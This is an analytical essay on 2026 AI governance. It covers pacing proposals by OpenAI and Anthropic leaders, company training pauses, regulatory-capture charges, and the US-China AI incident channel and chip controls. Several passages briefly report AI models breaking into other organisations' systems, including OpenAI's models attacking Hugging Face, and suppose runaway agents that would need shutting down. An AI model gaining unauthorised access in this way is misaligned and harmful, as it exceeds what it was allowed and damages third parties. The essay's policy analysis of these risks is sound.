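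A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Their proposal was stricter in this respect than Amodei's, which would let capabilities keep growing as long as safety kept up.

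They wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in four at every step has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability improves to one in two. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on this measure but had not specified what developers must achieve before crossing them or who would check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

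Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, but they gave no figure and named no enforcer. Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so companies would need a common test before they could agree on a number. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts text, so a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether a model is likely to break into a computer. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

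| Proposal | Main demand | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Tools for a possible slowdown | Left open |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies, then agreed limits on progress | Evaluators would check; agreed limits would need government support |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | The companies themselves |
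| Amodei, November | Mandatory tests, a waiting period and safety thresholds | A regulator that can block training and release |
| OpenAI, November | Limits on AI's capabilities relative to people's | Left open |

Amodei's November plan is the only one that clearly changes a company's incentives, because a developer loses less by stopping if it expects a regulator to stop its rivals too. But the plan requires Congress to act, and Trump had already refused to slow the industry down.

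### What the companies gave up

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company's safety work was not good enough by January. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time.

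Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a year with six idle weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay therefore concedes meaningful time to competitors but only slightly reduces the speed that worries Amodei.

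OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Altman and Brockman said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Brockman said OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman put off selling shares to the public in 2026, saying OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company.

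Outsiders can't easily check most of these sacrifices. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The evaluators could eventually provide better evidence. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

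OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, although it held back the general release of some newer ones until it could detect misuse better. These releases don't contradict the essay, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, but they gave customers little reason to notice a slowdown.

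### Regulatory capture

Since 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear to get rules that protect it from competitors. After the September essay, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were only seeking favourable rules or trying to influence the election.

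The two companies' pauses partly met his challenge, but they do not disprove the charge, because six lost weeks would be a small sacrifice for years of protection from new competitors. Critics gained better evidence in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

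Part of Amodei's reply is in his November plan, which says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that a company that obeyed them should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. One would expect a company seeking protection to ask for the opposite. The rules would also apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not need a large legal staff. But it would need one if it caught up, when Anthropic would have the most reason to want to stop it.

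The economist Alex Tabarrok defended the companies on different grounds. He argued that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are wary of the industry. The leaked bill weakens this argument, since Anthropic had been promoting the bill before the public could read it.

Rules may also be too weak to protect anybody. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy a California law in addition to its own existing policy. He expects companies to satisfy a badly designed reporting rule with paperwork. Weak rules seem more likely than rules that perfectly shield Anthropic, because others would also lobby over the wording.

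### Share offerings and the question of motive

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down can keep its lead longer. Karpf concluded that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

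Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution, because a major stock index added the company the same day, forcing funds that track the index to buy its shares.

Amodei agrees with Karpf on the main point, writing in November that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's share offering is also some evidence against the idea that both companies were only trying to sell shares. The companies' motives matter less if an outside body can enforce the rules.

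### Competition law and rivals who stay out

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for new legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators, but joint limits on training are the most likely to conflict with competition law.

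In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that all participating developers pause related work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They considered voluntary versions, a version with a shared auditor, and a version required by law. A legal requirement would avoid the problem of rivals making a private deal, and it would bind companies that refused to join.

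American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei wrote that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American companies slow down by more than their lead, which he put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead if Chinese developers kept to their current pace. Three mandatory waits of 60 to 90 days would use up six to nine months if each one delayed progress by its full length. American law alone can therefore provide some delay, but probably not the year or two that Amodei wanted.

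### Agreement without a joint pause

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the same essay within nine hours and described a danger that had not yet occurred. Beck's theory depends on this kind of shared anticipation. Meta's chief scientist had also signed the July statement, though Zuckerberg saw less need for joint action. The agreement does not show that they all thought the danger equally large, and judging by the game, one less worried competitor could be enough to keep the others racing.

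The developers hardly blamed one another. Amodei used OpenAI's accident as his main example but added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Altman and Brockman complained that they had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, but they did not accuse any company by name. Harsher accusations came from outside the companies and were mostly about their motives. Blaming competition was convenient for the developers because they all took part in it and none had to answer for it alone.

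As in the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI paused separately, and each kept the power to decide when to resume. By early December, no developer had accepted a binding limit on its progress in return for the same limit on a rival. Beck's strong claim requires a joint agreement in which the parties make significant sacrifices. The accord was joint but required little sacrifice, and the pauses, which required more, were not joint.

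Meanwhile, competition continued. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an aggregator's account that should be treated with caution. If it is right, Google was launching models while Anthropic was delaying its next training run, two months after Hassabis had called Amodei's direction correct. As a defensive measure, Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it seeks a safety agreement with the Chinese government.

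## The United States and China on AI risk

Amodei's plan for a slowdown also needs an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments have signed joint warnings about AI since 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to alert each other to serious accidents. Over the same years, the United States tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese developers need, while China built up its own supply and threatened to retaliate.

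### Who signed and who refused

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised research and further meetings, but they set no limit on what anyone could build.

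Later summits produced more texts, but the two countries often disagreed about which to sign.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military AI) | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

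In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the summit declaration, as did Britain, which complained that the text was vague about global governance and included too little about national security. More than 80 countries joined the New Delhi declaration, but it relied on voluntary measures. The promises made at the summits did not become more demanding between Bletchley and New Delhi, even though the models became far more capable.

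Officials from the two governments also held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the rule for itself in 2022, but China apparently had not stated it publicly before. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision.

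### Two versions of the September agreement

President Trump's government resumed the talks. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May meeting and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

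Trade officials did much of the preparation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes talks in New York on 20 September, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI as well as trade. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

The results appeared in two official texts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

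| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

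Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The difference matters if the two words refer to different technologies. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a channel limited to that kind of AI would have covered none of the previous summer's break-ins. If officials ever write down which incidents require a warning, they will have to decide what "superintelligence" covers.

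Neither text names a specific risk or requires anyone to act within a set time after an accident. The leaders' remarks differed more than the texts did. At the White House, Xi said the two countries were responsible for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

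The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump gave reporters a relative-gains argument against sharing with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026). He put the American lead at a year or more and said that China, because it was behind, wanted to stop American progress.

### What a working channel needs

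Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

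| Requirement | What was public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents to their own government | Partial rules in both countries |
| A threshold for warning the other country | No definition beyond "serious" incidents |
| Named staff | Nothing |
| Protection of sensitive information | Nothing |

Both countries' incident-reporting rules have gaps. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But its definition of a critical safety incident may leave out a break-in that injures nobody, and no federal law imposes a similar duty on all AI developers. China requires companies that run computer networks to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule suits the victim of an attack better than a developer whose model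 has attacked someone abroad.

A company must also notice an accident before anyone can report it through any channel. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

A few comments suggest how serious an incident would have to be before one government had to notify the other. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier talks had dealt with incidents serious enough to affect national security. Triolo suggested a lower threshold, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent had entered a minor Chinese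 website without authorisation, Washington would have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

A low threshold for sending warnings leads to more of them and more embarrassment, but it also gives staff practice. A channel reserved for catastrophes might go unused for years, and the people on each end would then have to judge an unfamiliar message from a rival during an emergency. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents at least requires a contact point available at all hours.

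The government that receives a warning also has to believe it. Suppose an AI agent from one country disrupts another's power grid, and officials in the second country initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that it was an accident. They expect the first country to send a warning saying it was an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents and 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning would then raise their estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43 per cent, so they would still think an attack more likely. If they expected a false warning after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, a warning would raise their estimate to 82 per cent.

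Silence would lower it to about 3 per cent in both versions. Officials would have learned nothing from silence without a channel, but once one exists, a country that doesn't use it looks guilty. This gives a government some reason to report its accidents even without a formal penalty.

To make false claims harder, the sender would have to supply evidence, such as records of what the agent did and what its developer had asked it to do. Those records could reveal how a company builds its models or how a government detected the problem. Making warnings believable therefore also requires protecting sensitive information, and rivals will find that requirement the hardest to agree on.

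An agreed communication line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments also promised in Washington to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

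On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the American side wanted, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging more than published methods would require giving up some secrecy. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

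### Shenzhen: an unwritten understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans need to be involved when armed forces use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as calling this very important.

VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The closest statement in the Chinese account is Xi's remark that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not mention armed forces in that remark. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump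 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent himself described it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would be a large concession, because it would rule out defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades. The second would allow an armed drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation.

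The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who must approve 100 targets in an hour is involved but has only 36 seconds for each and will probably accept most of what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He said that China's armed forces want AI because it could help them decide faster than an enemy.

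American policy already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so on the narrower reading the United States promised nothing new. The 2024 nuclear statement covered far fewer decisions, but both governments put it in writing. At the A Coruña summit on military AI, nine months before Shenzhen, both declined to join 35 countries in affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. If they have since changed their positions, a written text would be the obvious way to show it.

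### The chip rule of the same week

Training a capable model takes thousands of specialised chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022, though Trump later allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a repost of news coverage, reports that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Besides the rule's security benefit, the exemption may help American cloud companies compete with local ones.

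China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and could retaliate by letting the suspension expire as due later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the warm reception in Shenzhen as partly an attempt to prevent further controls.

Both governments showed restraint. Trump postponed tougher limits before his trip, saying he didn't want to insult China just before arriving, and suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. Xi asked the two countries to manage constructively any disagreements they could not resolve at once. But their restraint protected a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and neither government offered a limit on AI in exchange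 for one from the other.

Amodei accepts the safety argument that chip controls lengthen the American lead and so give American developers more time to slow down. This works only if they use the lead for that purpose, and Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion, that the country should stay ahead and not slow down. Controls also make an agreement harder to reach, because a joint limit on progress would look to China like a promise to stay behind. The controls may also be becoming less effective, since Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it developed its own chips.

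### Copied models and dangerous models

American developers accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most American companies forbid rivals from distilling their models.

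OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also argued that copying could reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, which would make it a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

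The accusation of copying is plausible, because the technique is easy and the motive is strong. But most of the evidence is in records held by the accusers, who have a commercial interest in restricting these competitors. Even if the accusation is entirely true, it doesn't show how much of China's progress came from copying. American developers are also in a weak position to complain, because they trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking.

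Bessent went further in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Attackers probably use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and modify. But the models that had broken into other organisations' systems during that year's tests came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Bessent's remark leaves out the American part of the problem, and this kind of omission is one of the signs of blame-shifting.

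Chinese complaints concern both US technology controls and the fears used to justify them. For years, the foreign ministry has accused Washington of stretching national security to hold back Chinese technology. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks out of fear that China was gaining an advantage. They expected the United States to tighten its controls anyway, which it did, and thought tighter controls would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

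In September, Xi called on the two countries to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness meant rejecting zero-sum games and "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. The principle is sensible, but it is also convenient for China, which is behind, and China itself restricts exports where it controls the supply.

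The complaint about export controls is partly accurate, since American officials say openly that they want to preserve a lead over China. When the same officials propose safety measures, the Chinese government has some reason to suspect that the proposals are also meant to preserve that lead, even when they aren't.

### A cheap safeguard or just talk

Rival countries may need an incident channel more than friendly ones do. If a Canadian AI agent damaged an American power station by mistake, officials in Washington would probably believe Canada's explanation. They might not believe the same explanation from China, and retaliating by mistake could do more harm than the accident. On this view, the agreement is worth having because the two countries will go on competing.

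The Cold War offers a good precedent. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Eight months later, they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Both agreements came out of the same negotiations, so the first did not necessarily lead to the second. But the two countries were evidently able to agree on warnings while they were still rivals.

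The 1971 agreement also imposed duties that the American and Chinese texts lack. It specified which incidents each side had to report to the other, and it required each side to do everything it could to make any weapon involved harmless. A comparable AI agreement might oblige a government to have a runaway agent shut down as well as to warn the other country about it.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is close enough to the American level to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation, but that talks could still build confidence and help each side understand the risks. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the governments might want to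 start with farm trade because it was relatively easy. The same reasoning may explain why they chose an incident channel before any limit on AI.

A sceptic can reply that the governments have announced an AI dialogue, or the intention to hold one, after each of their main meetings in 2026 but have not published a procedure. Neither government has yet had to slow a developer, admit an inspector or hand over a record as a result. The chip rule of 16 November had immediate consequences, unlike the dialogue.

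The sceptic is right that the agreement has demanded little so far, but a warning system is unusual because most of the sacrifice comes when a government uses it. The government must then admit to a rival that one of its companies has lost control of a model, perhaps before the victim knows. Signing the agreement therefore reveals little about whether a government will give that warning. Stronger evidence would be named staff, tests of the line, and above all a warning that arrives before journalists or the victim discover the accident. Until then, the agreement is a reasonable first step that has not yet led to cooperation requiring real sacrifice.

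### A common danger and no common limit

The two governments agree that an AI accident could harm both of them and that a machine should not start a war. They agree on less beyond that. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching, while Xi spoke mainly about safety and control. Neither has publicly adopted the American developers' main fear, recursive self-improvement. The case therefore tests Beck's strong claim less fully than the pandemic did, when both governments faced deaths from the same disease.

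The United States and China have blamed each other less harshly over AI than over COVID-19, at least at the level of their leaders, who praised each other in public while their officials complained. One reason may be that no AI accident has yet killed large numbers of people in either country. Research on blame avoidance suggests that accusations would be harsher after such an accident. The two governments would be most tempted to ignore a working communication channel at that point, even though it would be especially useful.

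Defensive competition has gone much further than cooperation. The chip controls have the force of law, with licences and an effective date, whereas the safety measures consist of two short paragraphs and an oral report by the Treasury secretary. The controls may also become stricter, since Democrats made gains in the November elections and have signalled that they will press for this when the new Congress meets in January.

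A wider agreement would face the same obstacle. The British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI, but in September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". A pact without the United States could bind many countries and still leave out most of the leading developers, much as Kyoto left out the largest emitters. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could have put the Shenzhen understanding in writing while giving up almost nothing.
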